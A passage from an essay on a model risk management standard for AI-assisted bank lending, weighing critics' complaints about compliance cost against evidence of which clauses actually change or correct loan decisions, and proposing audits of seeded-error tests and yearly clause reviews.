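Past experience supports critics of standards like this one. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says the 2011 guidance led to heavy spending on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. Industry feedback and the OCC's own comments suggested that the guidance was also enforced more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the new framework's guide to evidence is more than 400 pages long. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial-market firms, has warned the FSB against turning its sound practices into prescriptive rules.

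The objection is partly right. No experiment has compared banks with and without such a standard, so nobody can claim that all twelve clauses together improve lending. A decision record doesn't improve the decision it describes. In the second run, the decision record for the joinery was nearly perfect, but the joinery still didn't get its loan.

The clauses differ in how directly they affect a decision. Looking for the source page for the profit figure changed the outcome in the first run. The stored reruns helped only after the complaint, when they let the bank correct the refusal and look for other firms with the same problem. An inventory entry by itself neither changes a decision nor helps correct one, so it should take minutes to write.

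Measurable conditions don't fully solve the problem, because people can aim for a good number instead of what it is meant to measure. A lending team that chose its own seeded errors could plant obvious ones and report a catch rate of 95%. So the risk function chooses the errors, and internal audit compares them with real mistakes from complaints.

The bank can also hold each clause to the standard it applies to the tool. Once a year, it could count the refusals reversed, faults found and hours spent because of each clause. For the review clause, it could also randomly choose which officers start writing down the normal profit first. If those officers catch no more seeded errors than their colleagues after six months, the bank should rewrite or drop the clause.
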